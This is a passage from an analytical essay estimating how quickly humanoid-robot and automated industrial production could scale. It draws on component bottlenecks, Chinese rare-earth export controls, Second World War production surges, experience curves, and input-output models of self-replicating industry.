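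McKinsey is less optimistic about strain wave gears, which it considers structurally hard to scale. A new line needs special tooling and measuring equipment, and customers test the gears for a long time before they accept a new supplier. McKinsey worries less about cycloidal reducers, since other industries use them and factories can expand their production more easily. This reverses the order in the table, where the supply of cycloidal reducers runs out at half as many robots as the supply of strain wave gears. The table is based on current output, while McKinsey looks at how hard it is to add more. The difficulty of expansion matters more in a sudden surge, so strain wave gears may be the more serious problem after the first year or two.

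According to Interesting Engineering, the Chinese company Leaderdrive has gone from almost nothing to about 10% of the world market for strain wave gears within a few years, and its revenue grew 47% in 2025. It is investing in capacity for another million gears a year, enough for about 83,000 humanoids at 12 gears per robot. That is more humanoids than the whole industry will make in 2026, but less than 1% of ten million robots.

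If suppliers quadrupled their output of every kind of reducer and nothing else changed, the next shortage would be of torque sensors and encoders, which would run out at 1.25 million robots. Denain and Rivière caution that their figures for these parts are probably too low, because suppliers publish little. But McKinsey independently lists force and torque sensors among the parts most likely to run short. Technicians have to calibrate each sensor carefully, with little automation, and car makers don't use them on a scale that would already have built up supply. McKinsey also lists roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, because few firms can make them and they have few substitutes.

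### Costs and orders

McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, while the industry's long-term target is less than $20,000. Actuators account for 40 to 60% of the cost of parts, compared with 10 to 15% for computers and 5 to 10% for batteries. In a robot with $30,000 of parts and 28 actuators, each actuator would cost roughly $430 to $640. To reach $20,000 with the same proportions, makers would have to cut that to roughly $290 to $430.

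Larger production runs would lower these costs, but suppliers will not build dedicated production lines without firm orders, and buyers are waiting for cheaper robots. Most humanoid makers therefore design their own actuators and pay for the tooling themselves. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times, but the five largest makers accounted for 86% of world shipments in the first half of 2026. All the others together shipped only about 3,000 robots, so most of them cannot offer a gear supplier a worthwhile order.

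A jump in what robots can do would break this deadlock, because employers would pay far more than $30,000 for a machine that did a person's job. Other obstacles that McKinsey describes would remain, because suppliers also want designs that stay the same for several years and connections that fit more than one make of robot, and neither exists yet. A gear factory built for this year's elbow joint could be obsolete before it reaches full output. AI could help by redesigning robots around parts that many suppliers already make.

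One large car-parts company has already signed three deals for humanoid actuators in five months and become a major supplier in less than two years. McKinsey uses this example to encourage other suppliers, so it is unlikely to be typical. But it shows that a firm with the right machines can enter the market faster than a new firm could build a factory.

### Magnets and Chinese export licences

The strong, compact motors in a humanoid's joints depend on magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. According to McKinsey, China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and has about 90% of the capacity to refine them and process magnets. Musk has said that magnet supply has already affected production of Optimus.

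Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a licence for magnets and for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. Officials decide on these licences case by case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). If the suspension lapsed, companies outside China would need Chinese permission to sell certain goods on to third countries, and Chinese firms and citizens would need permission to export magnet-making technology or help foreigners with it (聯合新聞網, *川習APEC峰會鋪路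 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*, 2026). Robot makers abroad could probably manage with slower magnet deliveries for a while, but the restriction on help would also hold back the foreign magnet factories that could end their dependence on China.

Later in November, China extended a separate suspension of its ban on exports to the United States until 27 January. The ban covers gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which toolmakers use for cutting and grinding. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VOA that the general licensing requirements remain (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

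The licences have not stopped the trade. Magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, although Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, describes tight supply to the United States and new restrictions on Japan. Shipments to the United States fell 20% in August, to 512 tonnes, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). In September they recovered to 604 tonnes, while Japan received 172 tonnes and all countries together received 6,165, according to Chinese customs data cited by 최 in *中 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축*.

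Robots need only a small part of this. Assuming each humanoid contains three kilograms of magnets, a million humanoids would need 3,000 tonnes, about half of what China exported in September. China's shipments to the United States that month would be enough for 200,000 robots. A shortage is therefore much more likely to come from China refusing an export licence than from a lack of magnets. Chinese companies make more than 97% of humanoids by TechNode's count, so a refusal would barely reduce world output at first. It would mainly prevent other countries from building their own industry, even if they had the factories and the reducers.

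### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario. At the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Buyers then want as many as they can get. Much of 2028 goes into building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030.

They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then. Five to ten million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and the factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These humanoid figures are somewhat lower than the 10 to 30 million they estimate from past surges in production. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which are easier to make, is 8 to 15 million a year.

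Even the low range depends on how many reducers go to humanoids. A fourfold increase would bring production of cycloidal reducers to eight million a year, enough for two million humanoids, or one million if makers of arms and other machines took half. "Clearly achievable" is therefore a little strong, unless suppliers expand beyond their present plans or designers switch to other gears. Both seem likely if demand is as high as the scenario assumes.

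The middle range is a much bigger step. Output would have to double about every five months to go from 200,000 to five million a year in two years. Humanoid makers doubled their output every six months when they were starting from almost nothing. The faster pace may still be possible, because production could jump if several large factories opened at once. But every supplier would have to expand almost as fast, and one delay could leave new factories short of parts.

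These figures are also yearly production rates, and fewer robots than that would be at work. If output stayed flat through 2028 and then grew steadily to five million a year, factories would have made only about three million humanoids in the scenario's three years. If each robot ran 6,000 hours a year and each person worked 2,000, those robots could replace at most nine million of the billions of people who do physical work.

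The estimate leaves out robot labour and AI management. Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production have put enough capable robots to work. On the earlier staffing figures, assembling ten million humanoids would take 120,000 workers. About 1% of one year's output could replace them all, but the factories would still be short of reducers. Robots would probably speed up production much more by constructing buildings, running reducer lines overnight and making the machine tools that cut the gears.

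## Past surges in the production of hardware

Counts of parts and factories indicate what would run short if demand for robots jumped, but not how quickly manufacturers could fix the shortages. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for complex goods. For each case, they estimated the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column gives the second factor divided by the first.

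| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
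| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Four of the six industries accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, the range Denain and Rivière apply to robots. These averages don't include the time it took to produce the first output, which is clearer from the history of two of them.

### American aircraft

In 1938 the United States made fewer than 4,000 planes, largely by hand. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 a year. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, the weight of military airframes that factories delivered rose more than fortyfold between 1940 and 1944, which means it multiplied by about 2.5 each year on average.

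Britain and France paid for the start of this expansion. Their orders roughly quadrupled America's capacity to make aircraft engines and may have brought peak production forward by as much as a year. The American government's own orders nearly stopped in the summer of 1940, because Congress had lowered the limit on profits and manufacturers feared being left with plants they no longer needed. Tax rules made them write off a new plant over 16 to 20 years, but the emergency might end much sooner. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress then replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants in five years. The government eventually paid 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

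A new assembly plant took 18 months on average to produce its first acceptable plane and 31 months to reach full operation. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced a single plane. Enlarged older factories made most of the planes during the first year of the war. William Knudsen, the car executive who helped run the programme, had expected about 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*.

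General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) describes how aircraft manufacturers ran short of machine tools, worried about aluminium supplies and lost some of their skilled workers to the draft. The Army Air Forces got many of these workers excused from military service.

The car industry had tools, engineers and experience of mass production, but at first neither aircraft companies nor car makers wanted to convert it to war production. Aircraft companies feared new competitors. Car makers were having their best years since 1929, and none of them would give up production unless its rivals did too. They said that only 10 to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. The government stopped passenger-car production at the end of January 1942, and by June about 66% of the tools were being used for war work. Car companies went on to build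 more than half of the aircraft engines.

Converting a factory usually took less time than building one, but not for engine plants. A new plant and a converted car-engine factory both took about 23 months to reach full production, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new building. Machinery and equipment also accounted for 61% of the money the Army Air Forces oversaw, compared with 35% for buildings. Denain and Rivière's estimate of six to ten months for converting a car plant to humanoids could be too short if the new line needs machines that nobody has in stock. Modern machine tools are easier to switch between products, so the delay might be smaller today.

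At its Willow Run plant in Michigan, Ford tried to build B-24 bombers the way it built cars. It delivered the first in September 1942, but a year later army officers were so worried about the delivery schedule that they suggested a government takeover. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944. The Henry Ford's *Overhead View of Tool and Die Department, Willow Run Bomber Plant* notes that aircraft needed constant design changes, which made a standard assembly line hard to use. Humanoid makers also change their designs often, so they could have the same problem.

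Factory space limited production less than planners had expected. Average airframe floor space grew about eightfold between 1940 and 1944, while output by weight per square foot rose about fivefold. Extra shifts and heavier planes explain some of the rise in output per square foot, but better production methods also helped. Estimates of the space needed for robot factories could be too high if they don't allow for similar gains.

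### Synthetic rubber

Early in 1942 Japan cut off 97% of America's supply of natural rubber. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts American output of synthetic rubber in 1941 at barely 8,000 tonnes, most of it unsuitable for tyres.

GR-S, the main synthetic rubber made during the war, combined three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene. Companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to redirect and little experience of making it in quantity. In this respect rubber was harder to scale up than humanoids are, because humanoid makers can buy reducers from suppliers to other industries.

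*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) traces much of the delay to decisions made before any construction. Oil company executives discussed a synthetic rubber programme with military planners from January 1939, and the basic design was ready by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on expensive plants. He later agreed to a smaller version, but nobody had started building a butadiene plant by Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 the government set a target of 400,000 long tons a year, and by April it had doubled the target.

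Construction went quickly once it began. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week. The units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber started operating seven months after construction began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The plant shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943 and had made a million pounds by the end of May. Time's *Rubber*, a report from the period, gives the rubber plant's capacity as 90,000 tons a year, so it ran at about 3% of capacity in those first two months.

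The growth was uneven. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, national output of GR-S was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew 49-fold from 1942 to 1943, 3.7-fold the next year and only 13% the year after. Denain and Rivière's multiplier of 4.65 is a reasonable average, but applying it from the day of the shock would predict much more rubber in the first year than anyone could make.

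Planners gained time by also making butadiene from alcohol. The original design relied on petroleum, which needed complicated plants and processes that nobody had tested at scale. Plants that used alcohol were simpler, and the government ordered whisky distillers to switch 60% of their capacity to industrial alcohol. By June 1944, plants that used alcohol had made about three-quarters of all the butadiene. But Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* estimated that corn added 14 cents to the cost of a pound of rubber, while the equivalent petroleum added a cent or less.

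Shortages continued even after the supply of butadiene grew. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products, and the blend took up to a third more labour to process. From January to August 1944, the capacity of the mills that mixed the blend limited how much rubber the country could use. A shortage of workers was the limit for the rest of the year, and then a shortage of carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber, in early 1945. Robot makers could similarly run short of torque sensors after resolving a shortage of reducers.

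### What the surges imply for robots

Quadruped output doubles about every ten months, so it grows by a factor of $2^{12/10}$, or 2.3, each year. Denain and Rivière assume that a demand shock would multiply this rate by 1.4 to 2.2, which gives a yearly factor of about 3.2 to 5.1. The new doubling time in months is

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(2.3 \times a)},$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. It comes to about seven months for $a = 1.4$ and five months for $a = 2.2$. The published range is slightly wider, at five to eight months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, which now grow more slowly, Denain and Rivière expect 10 to 16 months.

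For humanoids, the calculation starts from the same 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 as the estimate from parts, with output growing 2.5 times a year before the shock. Three years at the faster rates lead to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The result depends heavily on which cases count as comparable:

| Acceleration | Humanoid growth per year | Output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
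| None | 2.5 times | 3 million a year |
| 1.2, as for world drone output | 3.0 times | 5 million a year |
| 1.4, the low end of the range | 3.5 times | 9 million a year |
| 2.2, the high end of the range | 5.5 times | 34 million a year |
| 4.65, as for synthetic rubber | 11.7 times | 320 million a year |

Leaving out the two extremes, synthetic rubber and drones, has a large effect on the answer because there are only six cases. There are good reasons to leave them out, but also reasons to keep them. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, so its early growth rates were bound to be enormous, but humanoids also start from a small base. The drone figure covers the whole world, although production for the war in Ukraine rose from small workshops to more than two million drones a year. But drones are the most recent case and the only one that is a kind of robot.

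Multiplying the growth rates is also questionable. Humanoid output is already growing quickly, so an acceleration of 2.2 would make it grow 5.5-fold a year, faster than any of the six industries grew after its shock. If humanoid output grew at the rates of the four middle cases, between 1.7-fold and 4.47-fold a year, it would reach only 1 to 18 million by the end of 2030. Neither method is clearly right, because fast growth before a shock may mean that an industry is easy to expand or that companies have already made the easy gains.

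The calculation also assumes that growth speeds up immediately, which did not happen with bombers or rubber. If humanoid output stayed on its old trend through 2028 and accelerated only in the following two years, it would reach about 6 to 15 million a year. This is closer to the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible based on parts and factories. Much of the gap between their two estimates may therefore come from the time needed to build the first new plants.

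### How costs fall as production grows

An experience curve is the observed fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows. In its usual form, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $Q$ is cumulative production, $c$ is unit cost and $c_0$ is the cost when production had reached $Q_0$. The fall per doubling, or learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later helped plan the wartime expansion, found in 1936 that the cost of planes fell by about 20% per doubling. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that the cost of their raw materials fell by only about 5%.

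The learning rate varies a lot between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) describes a 1984 survey in which most learning rates were between 5% and 40%. This makes a large difference over several doublings. Manufacturers will have made about 70,000 humanoids over 2025 and 2026, and eight doublings would bring the total to about 18 million. A robot that costs $100,000 to make now would then cost about $66,000 at a learning rate of 5%, $17,000 at 20%, or less than $2,000 at 40%. The last figure is hard to believe, because the metal, magnets and electronics would probably cost more than that.

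Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. They range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. For robots, the investment firm ARK estimates one doubling, which is a learning rate of 50%. That estimate is a poor basis for a forecast because it is above the range in the 1984 survey and ARK did not publish its raw data.

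Experience might also not be the cause of the falling costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) suggests that large production may instead attract more effort to improve a technology, because there is more profit to make. Or costs may fall with time, as researchers elsewhere improve materials and tools. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when production grows at a steady rate, predictions based on time are nearly the same as those based on experience.

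A surge in production would help show whether costs fall with cumulative production or with time. Suppose cumulative production had been doubling every two years, and costs had fallen 20% with each doubling. Eight doublings in the next four years would then cut costs by 83% if costs depended on production, but by only 36% if they depended on time. An estimate based on steady growth could therefore greatly overstate how much cheaper robots would become during a sudden expansion.

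### The cost of building fast

Production costs tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience, but rushing can raise them. Forethought argues that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two, with "very large cost penalties". It expects little penalty if the doubling takes two years. It doesn't quantify these penalties, and the wartime records provide only some of the data needed to estimate them.

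Overtime is probably one of the smaller costs. If the builders at Institute earned time and a half for every hour beyond 40 a week, an 84-hour week would have raised their average hourly pay by 26%. After Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces also put factory construction on a 24-hour schedule and paid the extra cost.

Scarce machinery is harder to deal with, because an industry buys far more new machines while it is growing than afterwards. Suppose reducer makers use grinding machines that last 20 years. To double output in one year, they have to buy as many machines as they already own, plus about 5% to replace old ones. If output then stops growing, orders for new machines fall by about 90%. A toolmaker that expands to meet the first year's orders therefore risks having very few orders the next year.

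Early in World War II, manufacturers were short of machine tools, but surpluses appeared in 1942 and were substantial by mid-1943. In December 1942, four new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. This was not all waste, because the plants were still starting up, but the US government had to pay for them long before they were fully productive. One of its worst investments was an aircraft factory in New Orleans that cost more than $23 million and completed two planes before the war ended.

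Plants can also become idle once demand falls. The government shut the Institute plant in 1946, about three years after its first shipment. If a $100 million factory makes a million units a year, the building and machinery cost $5 per unit if it runs for 20 years, but $33 if it closes after three. Aircraft companies wanted faster tax write-offs in 1940 because of this risk, and gear suppliers now want firm orders for the same reason.

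The rubber programme cost $700 million to build and about $2 million a day to run, for a total of nearly $2.2 billion over two years of operation. Field calculates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million. This assumes that a huge increase in purchases would not have raised the price above 20 cents a pound, which seems optimistic. The comparison also measures the cost of preparing too late, not the cost of building synthetic plants in one year instead of two.

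Field also finds that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because companies switched from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Each new product could still get cheaper as workers and managers gained experience with it, but they started with little. If car makers switched to humanoids, they would probably also lose some productivity at first. None of this evidence shows how much more it would cost to double robot production in one year instead of two, which is the figure most needed for the forecasts.

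### Wartime orders and market demand

Wartime governments could redirect the economy in ways that robot makers cannot. They halted car production, and the Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed in 1942, called for the new rubber plants to get guaranteed priority for materials. The rubber programme usually got scarce valves, pumps and stainless steel before other industries did. The government also cut demand for rubber by rationing petrol and setting a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour to make tyres last longer. A robot maker that wanted more reducers would have to outbid other buyers or persuade suppliers to expand.

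But high profits can redirect an industry. In 1941 car companies were rich enough to compete successfully with weapons makers for metals and equipment, and the government had to restrict them. If a humanoid could earn back its price within months, its maker would have similar buying power. Car companies might also convert their plants willingly, because robots would be more profitable than cars. In 1940 military aircraft seemed less profitable than cars.

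Demand for robots could also last much longer. Denain and Rivière note that wartime production fell sharply as soon as the need ended, whereas billions of people do physical work that capable robots might take over. Suppliers who expected this demand to last would have less reason to worry about idle factories. In the first months, however, they might not know whether the robots were good enough to keep selling, and no government would cover their losses if demand fell.

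American industry also had a lot of unused capacity in 1940. Most aircraft plants were running little more than one shift a day, and grain surpluses from the Depression made it easier to produce the alcohol used to make synthetic rubber. Companies could raise output by adding shifts while they waited for new factories. If today's reducer makers already run their grinding machines day and night, they could not add shifts, and almost all growth would have to wait for new machines.

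## Estimates of how fast automated industry could copy itself

Wartime production surges are a poor guide to how fast a fully automated industry could grow, because wartime factories still needed people to run them. No fully automated industry exists to measure, so researchers use records of what today's factories own, buy and make to calculate how quickly their equipment could produce more equipment.

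### Two payback estimates

Forethought's research note, by Davidson and Hadshar, divides rapid industrial growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which brings the one-time gain of about tenfold. Robots then do the physical work, including building more robots. In the last stage, the machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the note suggests days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. A reader objected that engineers might do better than evolution. One of the two authors agreed that the estimate was not a true upper limit, but added that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

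The well-known estimate that automated industry could copy itself in about one year applies to the start of the second stage, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. Davidson and Hadshar reach this estimate in two ways.

One method compares the value of factories with what they produce. US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The note misprints both as billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would replace its own capital in

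$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

The other method uses the earlier example of a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The $240,000 is a manual worker's wage of $40,000, multiplied by three because the robot works day and night and by two because good AI control makes it more productive than the average worker. The note's text gives the ratios for both methods correctly, but its summary table inverts them, which would give about six months for factories and 2.4 years for the robot.

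Both results are payback times, which the note treats as doubling times. If manufacturers reinvested continuously, their capital would grow by 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out every year, growth would fall to 0.38 a year and doubling would take 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a fair round number, but partly because the note leaves out both compounding, which shortens the doubling time, and wear, which lengthens it.

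Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the factory estimate slightly, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and replacing it with robots would also cost money, but they expect the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. Their main adjustment is for better management. They think AI control could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the estimate from two years to between six and twelve months.

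This is a large gain to assume. Binder has since estimated the same effect more cautiously. Among American plants in the same industry, those at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. With that gain of perhaps 15%, the factory method would still give a doubling time of nearly two years.

The robot estimate needs a correction in the other direction, for the factory cost described earlier. Suppose a share $s$ of the robot's price pays for the factory when the owner spreads that cost over ten years. If the number of robots is to double in $T$ years, they have to earn

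$$240{,}000\,T = 100{,}000\left(1 - s + \frac{10s}{T}\right).$$

The doubling time is 1.1 years if the factory accounts for 20% of the price, and two years even if it accounts for the whole price. The note doesn't give a share, but its range at this point is also one to two years.

It then halves the result, on the assumption that half of a robot's cost is human mental work that AI would do almost for free. This reduction is a little too large, because faster doubling leaves less time to pay for factories, which raises their cost per robot. In the equation above, halving all costs shortens the doubling time by only about a third, to between 0.7 and 1.4 years, which is still close to one year. Davidson and Hadshar reasonably give this method less weight than the other, since it depends on the price and abilities of a robot that nobody sells.

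They expect the first real-world doublings to take something like a few years, a looser estimate than the one-year figure. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, while the latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth would then speed up if robots became cheaper to make. The note gives an estimate of one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three, starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and infinitely many would fit within six years. Physical limits or a slower fall in costs would have to end this pattern at some point, but the note's figures can't show when.

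### An economy that makes only machines and steel

Manufacturing figures leave out the power stations, mines and building firms that factories depend on, whose capital would also have to grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder includes them by using input-output tables, which are official records of trade between industries, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings.

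His model rests on one balance. In a year, an economy that reinvests everything has three uses for its output. Some goods disappear into the production of other goods, as steel does when a factory turns it into a car. Some replace worn-out equipment. The rest become additional equipment, and the amount needed for that is the growth rate multiplied by the capital that production requires. In symbols,

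$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx,$$

where $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry, $A$ the inputs that production uses up, $D$ the replacement of worn capital, $B$ the capital required and $g$ the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate that such an economy can keep up, and economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate.

A simple example is an economy with two products, machines and steel. Making one machine a year requires one installed machine and uses up 0.3 units of steel. Making one unit of steel a year requires two installed machines and uses up 0.1 units of steel.

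Suppose the economy has 500 machines, with 300 making machines and 200 making steel. Each year they produce 300 machines and 100 units of steel. The machine factories need 90 units of that steel and the steelworks need the other 10. If 10% of all machines wear out each year, 50 of the new machines replace old ones and 250 are extra. The stock of 500 therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 20% wear out, only 200 machines are extra, growth falls to 0.4 and doubling takes 1.7 years.

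Running the machines for longer has a bigger effect. If every machine worked twice as many hours, the same 500 would make 600 machines a year. With wear still at 10%, growth would be 1.1 a year, more than double the original rate, because output would double but only 50 machines would still need replacing. If twice the hours also meant twice the wear, growth would be 1.0.

### Results for the American economy

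Binder did this calculation with 398 American industries instead of two, using tables for 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives results for four levels of machine use. "Full production" means that plants use all their machines during their present shifts. "Emergency" means that they run day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the last level, they never stop.

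| Machine use | Free labour | Robot and computing costs included | Ten times those costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

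Each entry gives the yearly growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets. The rates are upper limits for these production methods and don't account for construction delays, poorer ores or goods that people consume.

The cost of robots makes little difference because most of what an economy has to copy is ordinary equipment and buildings. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while machinery makes up 17% and construction almost 20%. The middle column assumes a $30,000 robot body, and at that price growth is only slightly slower than with free labour. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at today's machine hours.

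The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is less certain than the table suggests. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing would match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. At the central value, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If each would have earned $60,000 a year, the server pays for itself in about three weeks. At ten times the computing per worker, that would take a little over six months. The table stops there, but Carlsmith's range includes a hundred times the central value, at which one server would replace 1.3 workers and take more than five years to pay for itself. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so very high computing costs might not last long, but they could slow growth in the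 first years.

Input-output tables have a reasonable record on questions like this. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, used his in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Binder also found similar growth rates for other industrial countries, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities in the American data.

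But the new calculation applies the input-output tables to a much larger change in the economy than Leontief did. Machinery's share of output has to rise from 1.1% to 17%. The calculation also assumes that each industry keeps its present mix of inputs as it expands. The mix for "machinery" is an average over very different products, so it would not show a shortage of one kind of grinding machine. Missing such shortages matters a lot in the years before the economy settles into steady growth, but little afterwards.

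### What wear and breakdowns do to the result

Official statistics estimate wear from the age at which companies retire their equipment. Binder therefore assumes that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however many hours it runs. Robots working day and night would surely wear out sooner. He also tested the assumption that wear rises in proportion to output. With free labour, this lowered growth at emergency hours by about 2.5 percentage points and the theoretical maximum by 9 points. Either reduction would lengthen the doubling time by less than two weeks.

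The effect is small because wear is slow compared with growth. American equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%, while the whole stock in this economy grows much faster. Some of the recorded loss also comes from machines becoming outdated, which would not happen if technology stood still. Buildings and pipelines decay mostly from weather, whether or not anyone is using them.

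Downtime has a larger effect. With robot and computing costs included, the doubling time is about ten and a half months at emergency hours and six and a half months with no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, because robots could service machines and change tools faster than human crews, but cutting tools would still wear out and equipment would still have to cool. Faster maintenance would therefore speed growth mainly by keeping factories running for more hours.

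The robots' own reliability hardly matters in this model. At a growth rate of 0.79, robots that last five years require yearly production equal to about 99% of the existing fleet, with 79 points for growth and 20 for replacement. If they lasted only one year, production would have to rise to 179%, and robot manufacturing would take roughly 2.5% of the economy's output instead of 1.4%. Repairs add even less, since even the least reliable robots in the earlier staffing example would require a fleet only about 8% larger, compared with the tenfold increase that Binder tested.

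But all of this assumes that machines do the repairs. If people have to do them, the number of technicians limits the size of the fleet, however much steel and machinery is added. In the growth models, automating maintenance therefore matters far more than making robots durable, at least once robots are cheap and their gears are no longer scarce.

### How Binder gets to four to eight months

The one-year result assumes the production methods that companies chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder thinks an automated economy would choose different methods and grow considerably faster. In the third part of his series, he estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year using only present or past technology, which means doubling about every four to eight months.

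He is most confident about removing what industry buys only because people work in it, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. If this is done and construction delays are as short as AI might make them, industry grows at a rate of 0.88 a year, doubling in nine to ten months. The management gain described earlier adds a little more.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. Suppose a factory can choose between a $100,000 machine that lasts 20 years and an $80,000 machine that does the same work for eight. Each year, the owner has to cover the wear plus the return that the money could have earned elsewhere:

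| Return available elsewhere | Yearly cost of the 20-year machine | Yearly cost of the 8-year machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 25% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 70% | $75,000 | $66,000 |

At today's returns, a durable machine is a much better buy than a disposable one, but in an economy that doubles every year, the extra money spent on durability could have built other machines. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder says that cheap, disposable infrastructure would therefore be preferable in a fast-growing economy. Such an economy would probably maintain less and replace more than makes sense today.

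Binder's upper figures depend on how much capital each type of equipment could save, which no one knows. An AI model, Claude, estimated those limits by judging the components one by one, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them. The limits raise the combined result only from 1.28 to 1.41 a year, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them, but neither number is precise to two decimal places.

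The last change is to use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers per tonne than a modern one but needed less equipment, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Binder let his model use American production methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, for the 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare. Combined with the other changes, this brought the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year, or a doubling time of four and a half to five months.

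This faster economy relies more on robots than the one in Part 1, because robots replace some of the machinery as well as the people. The robots' cost, dexterity and repairs would therefore matter more. An old-fashioned mill also requires a lot of varied handling, which current robots do badly. Pessimistic assumptions about robots weaken the four-month estimate more than the one-year estimate.

### A factory designed for the Moon

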